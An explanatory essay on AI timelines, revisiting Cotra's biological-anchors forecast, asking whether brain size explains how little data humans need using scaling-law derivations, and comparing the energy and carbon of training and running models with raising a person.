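| Computation in the largest runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computing | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Over six years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies effective computing by about 2,200, while 10.7-fold annual growth multiplies it by 1.5 million. Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth in training computation would widen the gap.

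Cotra based her forecast for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because it would have to do many things at once and researchers couldn't aim at it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that the forecast for algorithms was the part of her model she had researched least.

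When Crox put the corrected growth rates into the model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor mattered much less. He notes that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. The growth rate matters more because the model requires far more compute than GPT-3 used. The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 10¹¹ times GPT-3's training compute, an increase that takes about 20 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than this calculation suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow.

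Correcting the growth rate doesn't show that the anchors are right. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they improve about 700-fold in six years, so a training run of 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to roughly 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 100 times the lifetime hypothesis's median and a tenth of the short-horizon median. AI has not yet transformed the economy on the scale Cotra had in mind, which is some evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, though her estimate allowed for much higher totals and a new model's economic effects take time to appear. No run has come close to the medium-horizon median, so a date that depends on it is untested. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but this is weak support because they may be wrong for other reasons.

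Alexander also rules out the short horizon because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and are still not generally intelligent. But the horizon is the amount of experience behind each correction in training, not the length of the tasks a model can do. Most of a language model's training corrects it after every token, and models trained largely this way now complete tasks that take a person hours or days. Their success is better evidence for short horizons than against them, although reinforcement learning on long tasks has also contributed to it.

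Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected has not replaced neural networks, and progress has been as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But if current forecasts are correct, Yudkowsky was right to expect human-level AI well before the 2050s.

Faster algorithmic progress also weakens the link between the anchors and biology. The brain's 10²⁴ FLOP is fixed, while the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 would need only 10²⁴ by about 2028. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would eventually level off, but nothing in the lifetime anchor implies that the computation needed would stop falling at the brain's figure.

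## Whether brain size explains how little data people need

Large neural networks need less data than small ones to reach the same error, and the brain appears to be larger than any network that companies have trained. If size explains why people learn language from so few words, developers could build models that need as little data by making them bigger with the methods they already use. If it doesn't, the explanation must lie in how people learn, what they are born with, or what they take in besides words.

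### Synapses and parameters

Dwarkesh Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large. An essay on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI, uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times as large. Both model sizes are guesses. The largest K2 model has a published size of 375 billion parameters, and the same two synapse counts make the brain 270 to 400 times as large.

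Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues simulated one cortical neuron in detail and found that an artificial network with five to eight layers imitated it well. This suggests that a real neuron does more than an artificial one. But they didn't test the reverse, how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network. The brain may also leave much of the simulated detail unused. Byrnes compares this to a transistor, which physicists describe with 22 parameters even though a computer uses it only as an on/off switch.

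Other differences favour the machine. An image network can apply the same parameters at every point of a picture, while the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. According to the LessWrong essay, this is a small correction, because the early visual cortex has only a few per cent of the brain's synapses.

The size ratio is therefore very uncertain. Patel avoids this problem in the main argument by asking how much data a model would save with unlimited parameters.

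### The most that extra parameters can save

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit. Adding parameters reduces only the second term, and adding data reduces only the third.

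Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves that total almost unchanged. A model is *compute-optimal* if no such swap would reduce its error, which happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears. A smaller amount of data, D′, gives the same error as before if

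B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b,

which gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Only the two exponents matter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the law again. The last two rows of the table use newer fits by researchers at Meta.

| Fit | a | b | Largest possible data saving |
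|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| Meta, 2026, first set of models | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Meta, 2026, second set of models | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

Patel's figure of "a factor of ~10" is therefore slightly high, but he is right that other plausible constants wouldn't change the conclusion. A thousandfold saving would require both exponents to be about 0.1, roughly a third of the values Hoffmann and Besiroglu found.

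The law can also be applied to a network the size of a brain. Suppose this network has 100 trillion parameters and is trained on 280 million tokens, the amount of language Patel's 18-year-old has taken in. With the corrected constants, the law implies that it would predict text about as well as a network with 77 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. That second network is smaller than OPT-125M, the simple model in the BabyLM comparison.

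### Where the derivation may fail

Patel assumes a compute-optimal model, with about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train smaller models for longer because these are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. A model of 7.5 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has that ratio, and its size term is more than five times its data term. Unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs about 175-fold. For the largest K2 model, the reduction would be about 11-fold counting all its parameters and 73-fold counting only those active for each token. Both K2 figures are approximate because the law describes networks that use every parameter on every token.

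Size could therefore account for more of the gap than Patel allows, but it wouldn't account for all of it. The largest K2 model was trained on 151,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard, and a 73-fold reduction in data would still leave a ratio of about 2,000.

The law also assumes that size and data affect the error independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, the Meta work in the table, found that increasing both together helps more than the sum of the separate effects. They raised A/N^a + B/D^b to a fitted power before adding E, which made predictions for untested models more accurate, usually by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The formula for the saving stays the same, because equal error still requires an equal value of A/N^a + B/D^b. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices in the fitting can change the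 conclusions. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann's advice on how to divide computation between size and data.

A more serious problem is that the brain lies far outside the range of the experiments. Hoffmann's largest models had just over 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with more than 2.5 parameters per token out of their main fit, because the errors were much higher than the law predicted. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 350,000 synapses for every token the person hears or reads.

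Kim and colleagues explored that direction by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary methods, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, probably because it memorised the text. They fixed this by using up to 30 times the usual *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Error then fell steadily as models grew. They extrapolated that a single model of unlimited size would have an error of 3.43, but averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower error. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the averaged predictions of an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

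These results weaken Patel's conclusion that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". He is right about the curve for ordinary training, but modest changes in training produce a better one. The formula can't show how much such changes could improve the curve.

The law also covers only how well a model predicts text, mostly from the web. According to the LessWrong essay, models from 2022 were already better at this than people are, so a person who has encountered 280 million tokens hasn't matched a frontier model's error on web text. People need little data to hold a conversation or learn a board game, but the law doesn't predict how much a very large network would need to do the same.

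### Computing per word

A larger network also does more work on each word. The lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP covers 32 years, in which a person at Patel's rate would hear and read about 370 million words:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (3.7 × 10⁸ words) ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word.

The figures for models use the rule of six FLOP per token for each active parameter, with tokens converted to words.

| Learner | FLOP per word | How many times more a person uses |
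|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | – |
| Largest K2 model (23 billion active parameters) | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 15,000 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1,900 |
| Patel's frontier model, if all 5 trillion are active | 4 × 10¹³ | 70 |

The figure for a person is as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's speed. At Carlsmith's lower value of 10¹³ FLOP per second, a person would use slightly less computation per word than the model in the last row. The figure also includes everything else the brain does, such as seeing, moving and sleeping. But even if only a hundredth of the brain's work served language, a person would use about 150 times as much computation per word as the K2 model.

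A person can hear and read only so much in a lifetime, so a larger brain is one of the few ways to learn more from that data. AI developers have had plenty of text, and processing new text has usually been a better use of computing than trying to extract more from old text. By their standards, the brain gets far too little data for its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that compute-optimal learning would take about 10,000 times as much data as a person gets in a lifetime. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 10,000 times Patel's upper estimate for all the senses together and seven million times his figure for language.

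### Trading computing for data

If people learn from little data partly by doing more work on each word, models should be able to do the same. The simplest way is to train them on the same text again. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that the benefit fades quickly after about 40 passes.

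Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, got much more out of repeating the same data by saving many versions of a model instead of perfecting one. They trained on 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child gets. After every two passes through the data, they saved a copy, raised the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution, and continued training. Each new copy also learned from the previous copy's predictions. They then combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the most useful ones. After 960 passes in total, the combination predicted text as well as an ordinary model trained on 12.9 times as much data.

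This used about 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per word of the original text. That is 75 times as much as the K2 model used per word, but only about 1/200 of the figure for a person.

Another approach is to have a model write more text. Ordinary pretraining treats documents separately, so the model learns little from connections between them, such as those between a research paper and a program based on it. Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents, trained a model to write the second from the first, and used it to produce new documents for training. In their largest experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens but had only 50 billion tokens of real text. Mixing in the synthetic documents worked better than repeating the real ones 20 times. According to the LessWrong essay, it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from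 20 times as much real text. Finding the pairs and writing the documents required additional computation.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had an existing model rewrite each document 32 times. This helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting explanations into the original documents to make very long ones raised the figure to 1.80. Some of the gain may come from the rewriting model, Llama 3.1, having already been trained on some 15 trillion tokens. Yang's method avoids most of this problem because the model that wrote its text was trained only on the 50 billion tokens, though a separate outside model helped find the pairs.

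*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on data without any language helped a model learn text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a rule about their neighbours. The researchers generated grids using thousands of random rules and trained a model to predict what came next, which required working out each rule from the pattern so far. After 164 million tokens of this, the model learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster and ended with up to 6% lower *perplexity*, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. Training on the grids helped more than extra training on ten times as many tokens of web text.

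That result has not held up well. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment and at first found a 5.4% improvement. The gap closed when they changed the random values from which training starts, because the change helped the model without grids more. When total computing was held equal, the grids never beat ordinary text, and models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of real text predicted new text better than models given any of the artificial data they tried. Grids added as extra training did help models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion. So the method may still be useful when a model has only as much language to learn from as a child does, but it offers little to a frontier developer.

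The LessWrong essay gives an example of the same trade outside language. Dreamer 4, a program that plays the building game *Minecraft*, learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised in that simulation and learned to find diamonds without playing the real game. It did much better than earlier programs that had learned to imitate human players from 100 times as much data.

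These savings can't be multiplied together, since each study used a different baseline and some of the methods have the same effect. They may also shrink at larger scales. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that, in models of up to 600 million parameters, repeated or paraphrased text becomes a worse substitute for new text as the model and the supply of data grow.

### The dispute over a missing algorithm

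Byrnes guesses that, with the brain's still undiscovered learning algorithm, human-level AI will need only "one consumer gaming GPU" (graphics card), even for training from scratch. He bases this mainly on his own estimate of how much the brain computes, and less on sample efficiency. He grants that the size explanation is coherent, but rejects it because brains differ from language models in many other ways. People keep learning throughout life, plan with an internal model of the world, and don't learn by direct imitation as language models do. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a language model.

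A gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so it would need about 300 years to perform the computation in the lifetime anchor. Training on that card in one year would require an algorithm that uses 300 times less computation than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Byrnes expects such a reduction once engineers understand the algorithm, but the methods above don't support that expectation, because they reduce the data needed by using more computation.

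Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks that something fundamental is missing. According to the LessWrong essay, Bouchard concludes that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes replied to the essay that the two views are compatible. They differ mainly on how soon a solution will come, and the gap itself is poor evidence about that. Another commenter noted that nobody has a prototype that only needs scaling up, but that someone could invent one at any time and developers could then scale it up within a year. Bouchard's conclusion also assumes that an AI must learn as efficiently as a person to do what a person does, but even very inefficient training can be worthwhile when its cost is spread over many uses.

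The essay itself argues that nothing so fundamental is missing. Its author attributes the gap to the brain's size, inherited knowledge, sensory experience and the ability to practise in imagination. The author expects known methods, such as learned simulations, replaying old experience and synthetic data, to close most of the gap, but they would take more computing. The author thinks training human-level AI would take at least 1,000 times more computing than the best gaming card could supply. The author also thinks the brain's way of adjusting its synapses is unlikely to offer large savings, because the biologically realistic alternatives researchers have tried on computers generally work less well than the standard method.

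The cellular-automata result was the essay's best example of a method that saves both data and computing, but Stern's findings largely undermine it. This supports the author's view that developers will have to use more computing to save more data. But the methods on the list have worked separately, in computer games or with small amounts of text, and the author accepts that a few ideas are still missing, especially for learning a general model of the world.

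Mandal's experiment comes closest to testing the essay's view on language, because it used a lot of computing to train a model on a child's quantity of text. The model was still weak, answering 49% of a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%. The experiment used only about a thousandth of the computing in the lifetime anchor, so more might help, but the gains were already levelling off. Increasing the number of passes through the text from 256 to 960 raised the data saving only from about 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

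## The energy to raise a person and to train a model

Sam Altman remarked on the energy it takes to train a human during a question session that *The Indian Express* hosted in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* that Altman first dismissed claims that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per query. He accepted that AI's electricity use is a fair concern and said that the world needs to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. But he added that it also takes energy to train a human, namely "20 years of life, and all of the food you eat during that time".

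According to Tom's Hardware, Altman complained that people compare AI with human thought without counting what it took to make a person able to think. He included the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, though anyone who counts that for a person has to count it for the model too, because people wrote its training text. He said the fair test is how much energy a trained model uses to answer a question compared with a person, and that AI has "probably" already caught up on that measure. Altman thus brought human upbringing into the count and then proposed a test that leaves out training on both sides, so the two comparisons need separate calculations.

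### Twenty years of food and one training run

Suppose a person eats 2,000 kilocalories a day. One kilocalorie is 1.163 watt-hours (Wh), so 20 years of food comes to

2,000 × 365 × 20 × 1.163 Wh ≈ 17 million Wh, or 17 megawatt-hours (MWh).

That is a steady 97 watts. The brain uses about 20 of them, or 3.5 MWh over the 20 years.

Grok 4 has one of the best public estimates for a recent large training run. Epoch AI worked out from xAI's statements that the run took about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for the other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and by 0.75 because actual power use during training is usually about three-quarters of the peak:

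246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ kWh, or 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) cites 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-4 at about 50,000 MWh. The table divides these totals by three measures of the energy used to raise a person for 20 years. The last measure is an equal share of all the energy the United States consumes, including transport, heating and industry. Epoch AI's national figures imply about 81 MWh per American a year, or 1,620 MWh over 20 years.

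| Model | Training electricity | Brains for 20 years (3.5 MWh) | People's food for 20 years (17 MWh) | Americans' total energy for 20 years (1,620 MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | 370 | 76 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50,000 MWh | 14,000 | 2,900 | 31 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310,000 MWh | 89,000 | 18,000 | 190 |

Some articles understate the energy used to train GPT-4 by a factor of a thousand, apparently because of a mix-up between megawatt-hours and gigawatt-hours. At 50 MWh, training GPT-4 would have used only as much energy as the food needed to raise three people. It would also have used 1/26 of GPT-3's energy for about 70 times as much computation, and chips did not improve enough between 2020 and 2023 to explain that difference.

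If one counts only a person's food, as Altman did, training a frontier model takes far more energy than raising a person. If one counts all the energy an American uses while growing up, GPT-3 took less than one upbringing and Grok 4 took the equivalent of 190. The last column understates the models' relative energy use because it compares their electricity with the raw fuel used in raising a person. The data centre that trained Grok 4 ran mainly on mobile gas turbines, which turn less than half of their fuel's energy into electricity. Measured in fuel, training Grok 4 took at least as much energy as raising 380 Americans.

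Training Grok 4 took far more energy than a brain uses in 20 years, for two reasons. It took around 800 times as many operations as the brain performs in that time, which is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by Carlsmith's central estimate, and each operation took about 110 times as much energy. The figure of 110 is no more certain than the estimate of the brain's speed. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) similarly estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, which is 8 to 80 times what Grok 4's training achieved. Some of the latest chips have rated efficiencies that reach the bottom of that range when they use low-precision numbers.

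The totals are much closer for smaller models. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. The largest K2 model lies between the extremes. If its developers' machines used as much energy per operation as xAI's, its pretraining took about 1,240 MWh, which is close to GPT-3's total, though K2 is much more capable than GPT-3.

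The training totals cover only the final run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the final run used less than a quarter of research and development computing. The rest went into experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. If xAI's share was similar, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh, as much energy as the food of over 70,000 people. The food total also excludes the energy used to grow, transport and cook the food, and everything the child's teachers consumed.

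### Dividing by the number of users

ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If a training run the size of Grok 4's served that many people, each user's share of the energy would be 0.31 kWh, about what a human body uses in three hours. If research brings the total to four times the energy of the final run, each share rises to about 1.2 kWh, or 13 hours of the body's energy use.

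A person's upbringing can benefit many people too. If a doctor sees 10,000 patients over a career, the food for the doctor's 20-year upbringing comes to 1.7 kWh per patient. That is still more than the model's training energy per user, but by a factor of between one and six rather than thousands. The model's figure would be higher if it took as much energy to train as Grok 4 and attracted only a hundred million users. The number of users is also a poor measure for either side of the comparison, because one user may ask a single question and another may rely on the system all day.

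One model's final training run is a small part of the energy AI uses. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) calculates that training Grok 4 took about 0.2% as much electricity as all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. It judges that running models probably takes more electricity than training them. Altman's second comparison, energy per answer, therefore covers a larger part of AI's consumption.

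### Energy per answer

In June 2025 Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He gave no breakdown, but other estimates from that year are similar. Google estimated 0.24 Wh for the median text query to its Gemini model, and Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query. A 20-watt brain uses 0.34 Wh in 61 seconds, so by this measure the model uses less energy than a person who would need more than about a minute to answer the same query.

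That assumes the brain's energy is the right thing to count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) argues that comparisons of energy efficiency are meaningful only if they state which energy they include. One could count the whole body's energy, since a brain needs a body to work, or only the extra energy that thinking takes. An analysis reported by Quanta Magazine (2025) found that a brain uses only 5% more energy, or about 1 watt more, during a demanding task than at rest.

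The table shows how long a person could work on the energy used by one ordinary query, one long prompt to a reasoning model (33 Wh), or one instruction to a coding agent (150 Wh).

| Counted for the person | Power | 0.34 Wh | 33 Wh | 150 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy for thinking | 1 W | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 150 hours |
| Whole brain | 20 W | 1 minute | 1 hour 39 minutes | 7.5 hours |
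| Whole body | 100 W | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| An American's share of all energy use | 9,250 W | 0.1 seconds | 13 seconds | 1 minute |

Wong (2026), in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity*, an article in The Atlantic, objects that the brain uses significantly less energy than even efficient models do for simple queries. This is true of questions that a person can answer at once. Someone who knows the capital of Peru can say it in two seconds, in which the brain uses about a thirtieth of the energy of a ChatGPT query. But the brain uses more energy than the query when a person writes a page. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, and the brain uses about 17 Wh, or 50 times as much as the query. Even the energy that thinking adds to the brain's resting use is 0.8 Wh, more than twice the query's figure.

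The 0.34 Wh figure is also for short exchanges with mid-2025 models. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot in 2026 uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model. *How Hungry is AI?* tested 30 models in 2025 and put a short exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 0.9 Wh and one with a very long prompt at 4.2 Wh. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working at length before they answer, used more than 33 Wh for a long prompt, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025).

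Agents use more energy because they call a model many times for each instruction. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reported eight weeks of his own use in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). He typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which led to more than 14,000 model calls that processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the agent reread at each step. Since Anthropic doesn't publish energy figures, Hausfather applied three published methods to his token counts and estimated that he used about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt and 600 Wh for his median session.

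Hausfather is a heavy user, and other estimates vary widely. Our World in Data cites International Energy Agency figures of 1.1 Wh for a standard request to an agent and 50 Wh for one that involves reasoning. Hausfather cites Simon Couch's estimate of 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session and a range of 50 to 500 Wh per agent task from Watershed, an emissions accounting company. Hausfather's agents used 3.0 kWh on an average day, somewhat more than the 2.3 kWh in a person's daily food. Whether they used more than a person doing the same work depends on how long that person would have taken. If one prompt replaced a full working day, the agent used slightly less energy than a brain does in eight hours. If it replaced an hour's work, the agent used more than the whole body does in an hour.

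A person also has to write the instructions and check the results, and that time should count toward the machine's total. The comparison also changes over time, because machines become more efficient while the brain's 20 watts are fixed. Google reported that the energy of its median Gemini query fell 33-fold in one year. However, users keep giving models longer tasks. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks* states that energy per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in energy history, even as total consumption rises.

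### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp avoids choosing a particular task by comparing energy per word. People converse at around 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

He compared this with public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia chips, counting two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than the brain. Their advantage would be larger at the usual ratio of about four tokens to three words.

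The result depends on *batching*, in which a chip works on many people's requests at once. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes a lot of energy. Batching lets one fetch serve every request in the group, so energy per token rises sharply when there are only a few requests. A brain handles one conversation and doesn't need batching. The machine's advantage therefore holds for a busy data centre, but may not hold for a robot or a home computer running a model for one person.

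People also use the least energy per word in conversation. An author writing 300 words an hour uses 240 joules of brain energy per word, 40 times as much as someone chatting. Similarly, reasoning models may generate thousands of words of working for a short answer. Joules per word is a measure based on how much text a system processes, and it indicates little about how much useful work the system does.

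### Carbon per page

Tomlinson and colleagues compared the greenhouse gases emitted when people and AI systems write a page of text. They measured emissions in grams of CO₂e, which counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes. They assumed that OpenAI would retrain the model every month and that it would answer 10 million queries a day, which gives 1.84 grams per query. They added an informal estimate of 0.38 grams per query for running the model, for a total of 2.2 grams.

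To estimate a human writer's emissions per page, Tomlinson and colleagues took a country's annual emissions per person and counted the share produced in the time it takes to write a page. They assumed a speed of 300 words an hour, a rate attributed to Mark Twain. An American's 15 tonnes a year come to about 1.7 kilograms an hour, or 1,400 grams for a 250-word page. The figure for a resident of India is 180 grams. They conclude that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page. They report a ratio of 1,100 for ChatGPT and an American, but dividing 1,400 grams by ChatGPT's 2.2 grams per query gives only about 640. Presumably they assume that a query produces more than one page. For illustrations, they assumed that a human artist takes 3.2 hours per picture and found that AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less.

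The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk objected to the method in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. LCA stands for life-cycle assessment, the standard way to add up a product's environmental effects. His main criticism is that a person's annual footprint includes holiday flights, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He would accept counting the writer's food and office space. He also considers the list of AI equipment incomplete because it leaves out memory, network switches, cooling and buildings.

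Pauliuk also objects to comparing one AI-written page with one human-written page, because people may generate many AI drafts and use one, while an author's average speed already includes time spent on corrections. He doesn't dispute the direction of the result, since he expects a machine built to produce text to do it efficiently.

Comparing the ChatGPT query with the writer's laptop alone avoids the footprint problem. By Tomlinson and colleagues' figures, a laptop emits about 27 grams while someone writes the page, 12 times as much as the query. A user who asks for a dozen drafts and keeps one therefore causes about as much emission as the laptop. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites a later study in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, that also found a much lower impact per task for models than for human labour.

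The training share could now be much larger or smaller than 1.84 grams. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about 154,000 tonnes, 280 times as much as GPT-3. If such a model answered 10 million queries a day and its developer replaced it after a month, training would add about 510 grams to each query, nearly three times Tomlinson's figure for a page by an Indian writer. If it answered a billion queries a day for a year, training would add 0.4 grams. Training emissions per page are therefore low only if people use the model very heavily before a new one replaces it.

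### Whether the person's energy is saved

When ChatGPT writes a page for someone, that person still eats, breathes and heats a home. The immediate saving is the small extra energy they would have used to think and perhaps to run a laptop, while the model's electricity is an addition. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that the time people save may lead to new environmental impacts. A writer who finishes early and goes for a drive will emit far more than ChatGPT did in producing the page.

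The same objection applies to Altman's 20 years of food. Parents don't raise children to answer questions, and people eat that food however many models are trained. One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) says more bluntly that "training humans" is rather the point of our existence. A model's energy use can therefore be compared with the energy used to raise a person, but not offset by it.

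Average figures are still useful when a whole activity changes. If a company replaces an office with software, the building no longer needs heating and nobody commutes to it. These savings can be much larger than the brain's 20 watts, and Pauliuk would attribute this kind of energy to the work. The calculation still excludes the employees' food and holidays, because those continue after the job ends.

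Wong rejects the comparison for another reason. He thinks speaking of "training" a human puts people on the same level as products, while living a life includes struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering in search of beauty. He suspects AI companies either believe in the equivalence or find it good marketing, and he finds both possibilities alarming. A comment in Josh Brake's newsletter adds that anyone who disputes the sums has already accepted that a human life can be measured by energy going in and out. That is a fair warning about the language, but it goes too far as an objection to the arithmetic, because a hospital can compare the electricity used by two ways of reading X-rays without deciding what a radiologist's life is worth.

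### Emissions

Wong argues, more practically, that the concern about AI is its contribution to climate change, which energy totals can hide. The carbon that people breathe out comes from food, and plants recently took it from the air. Farming also produces emissions, but a megawatt-hour of food affects the climate differently from a megawatt-hour from a gas turbine. Grok 4's 154,000 tonnes equal the emissions of about 540 Americans over 20 years, using Epoch AI's figure of 14.3 tonnes per person a year. Mistral, a French developer, puts the emissions from training one of its models and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes, equal to those of about 70 Americans over 20 years.

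The AI industry's energy use is still modest but growing quickly. Our World in Data estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 0.5% of the world's electricity and as much energy as 180 million people get from food in a year. The International Energy Agency expects this use to triple by 2030. Ostrovsky estimates that about 65% of data centres' energy now comes from nonrenewable sources, compared with 57% for the US grid, because companies have built gas-fired plants to avoid waiting for grid connections.

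Cleaner power would change these emissions figures more than counting them differently would. Hausfather calculates that his year of heavy agent use would emit about 370 kilograms of CO₂e on the average US grid, and about 90% less on largely clean power. Altman also called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind and solar because the world now uses so much AI, to which Wong replies that the industry could also wait.

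## The time and money to produce a skilled worker

A training run lasts months, and an upbringing lasts about two decades. Calendar time flatters the machine because it ignores how many chips share the work. A run of 90 days on 100,000 chips uses

90 × 100,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 25,000 chip-years.

Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours, or about 28,000 chip-years. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a brain computes about as fast as one such chip at its peak. By that estimate, 90 days of training can include as much computing time as more than a thousand 20-year upbringings.

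### Training in parallel

In a data centre, different chips process different pieces of text at the same time. After each step, the training program combines their corrections into one new set of parameters, which all the chips then use. If some chips have just processed a chemistry textbook and others a French novel, the model has learned from both. A school can teach thirty children at once, but it can't combine what they learn, so none of them finishes sooner. Children also have to sleep, grow, and take in speech at the speed people talk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives human learning as an example of something that would be hard to speed up even if technology advanced ten times faster.

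Parallel training also has a limit, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. More chips let a developer process more text per step, but beyond a certain point the extra text hardly improves that step's correction to the parameters.

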